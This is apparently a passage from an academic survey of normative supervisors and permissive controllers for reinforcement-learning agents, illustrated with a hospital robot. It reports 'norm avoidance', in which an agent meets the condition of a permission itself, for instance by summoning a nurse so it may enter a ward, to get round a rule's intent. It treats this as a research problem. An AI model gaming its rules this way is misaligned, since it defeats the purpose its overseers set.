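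None of these logics distinguishes Code A from Code B unless an engineer adds a label for the purpose. The rule bases of defeasible deontic logic do, since Code B has one more rule. Instead of compiling such a rule base into a formula, one can keep it and consult it while the agent is running. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes how the normative supervisor does this whenever the agent enters a new state:

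1. It translates the labels of the state into facts and the norms into rules. A strong permission becomes a defeater.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes every forbidden action from the agent's options.
4. If no action is left, it restores those that conflict with the fewest applicable rules.
5. The agent picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

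When the hospital robot is at the ward door with a nurse, the defeater for escorted visits blocks the ban on entry, so the robot still has the option to enter.

The original version removed an action only if the prover could show that that particular action was forbidden, which caused trouble when an obligation could be fulfilled in more than one way. In one variant of the merchant game, the merchant must negotiate with bandits, either by handing over its goods or by singing. If the rules make both actions obligatory, each excludes the other, because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Neufeld therefore changed the test so that the supervisor adds each action to the facts in turn and counts the obligations that the prover cannot show to be fulfilled. The count is zero for both handing over the goods and singing, so the merchant can choose either.

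The rule base stores strong permissions as separate rules, and a change to it takes effect the next time the supervisor queries the prover. But the agent receives only a list of actions, which includes the lift under both codes, so anyone who wants to know whether the hospital granted permission for the lift has to check the rules.

Each call to the prover takes little time, in proportion to the number and length of the rules, but training requires a great many calls. Neufeld offers a lookup table as an alternative. Before training, the program fills the table with the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions.

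| Training episodes | Time with the prover | Time with the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 733 ms | 3.3 ms |
| 1,000 | 1,509 ms | 6.9 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,542 ms | 20.9 ms |

The table took 484 milliseconds to build, so on these figures it saves enough time to make up for that after about 330 episodes. Its size doubles with every additional label the norms mention, as it did when the prover compiled norms into LTL. Like the formula, the table does not distinguish a granted action from an unmentioned one, since both have an entry of zero.

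### Looking ahead

The supervisor checks only the next action. Neufeld illustrates the danger with a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. Driving down the street is legal all the way, but at the end the car can only trespass or reverse illegally, and the supervisor can only choose between the two violations.

An agent trained behind such a filter may have learned little about the norms. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in small grid worlds behind a shield that stopped them from collecting forbidden coins. When the agents had learned only from rewards, the average probability that they would avoid the coins without the shield fell below 0.2.

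Neufeld's remedy is to use the prover during training. The agent receives a second reward of −1 for every step that contains a violation, and it learns to prioritize minimizing the expected total of these penalties over its task. Among actions with equal expected penalties, it prefers those that violate the fewest obligations at that step. On a map with four dangerous areas that the merchant is forbidden to enter, it enters one that it could have avoided, because the detour would later have forced it through two more.

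This arrangement also needs no offsets like those used in restraining bolts. The prover applies the permissions before the agent receives any penalty, so a permitted act incurs none, and overlapping permissions do not add up to a bonus.

The supervisor cannot handle norms about time, because its underlying logic describes a single moment. Neufeld lists temporal obligations as future work. A permission to visit the ward once would need a label that records the first visit, as it did in a coloured transition system.

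### Permissions in the Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's (2026) dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on Neufeld's agent. Its agent learns with guidance from software advisors that represent different stakeholders. A reasoning program evaluates the advisors' arguments to determine whether a norm applies in the current context.

Alcaraz first defines permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, which is weak permission. A conditional permission then has a second role, as something that defeats a norm. An obligation Op together with a permission P(¬p|q) becomes

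(not q) → Op

For the robot, the ban on the ward and the permission for escorted visits become "if not e, the robot must stay out of the ward". This is a prohibition with an exception, much like G(¬e → ¬w), and the permission is no longer a separate statement. The permission to use the lift would drop out because it has nothing to defeat.

However, "not e" in the program means that the program cannot infer e, while ¬e in the LTL formula means that e is false. If the robot's camera fails and the robot cannot tell whether a nurse is present, the ban in the program therefore applies.

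Writing all the exceptions by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from behavioural data, including the reasons that bring a norm back into force. Because these exceptions reflect what people did, each may correspond to a permission that somebody granted or to a rule that everyone ignores.

An agent can also exploit a conditional permission by bringing about the condition itself. Alcaraz calls this kind of behavior "norm avoidance" and considers Neufeld's training method prone to it. The test environments differ in whether the agent itself or something else triggers the exception, and in whether the agent has a fully compliant route to its goal. For example, a hospital robot that may enter a ward only with an escort might learn to press the nurse-call button whenever the shortest route leads through the ward. It would be escorted on every visit and break no rule,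 but the hospital presumably did not intend the permission to be used this way.

### Controllers that keep choices open

In control engineering, a "permissive" controller selects a set of actions in each state, rather than just one as an ordinary controller does. The machine can choose any action from these sets without violating its specification. The program that constructs the controller is designed to leave as many actions open as possible. It accounts for the later consequences of each action, so it would keep the self-driving car out of the one-way street.

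An open choice lacks the source that a permission has, though the two can look alike. The hospital robot's controller leaves the lift available under both codes because using it does not lead to a violation of G(w → e). If the hospital later bans staff equipment and an engineer reruns the program, the new controller rules out the lift without any sign that Code B had granted its use.

Decisions unrelated to the code can also affect which choices stay open. Suppose the specification allows a 5% risk of a violation per day, and the robot could take one shortcut in the morning and another in the afternoon, each with a 3% risk. A controller that keeps no record of the morning can leave either shortcut open but not both. The program then closes the one with the smaller penalty under the designer's weights, although the hospital never chose between them.

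Some specifications have no most permissive controller. If the robot must eventually deliver a tray, a controller can let it wait ten moments or a thousand before setting off, but not indefinitely. However long a wait a controller allows, another could allow a longer one.

A controller may even rule out something the hospital has expressly permitted. Both codes permit escorted visits to the ward. But if the nurse can leave at any moment, the robot may be left alone in the ward before it can get out, which would make G(w → e) false. A controller that has to guarantee this formula must therefore keep the robot out of the ward even when a nurse is beside it.
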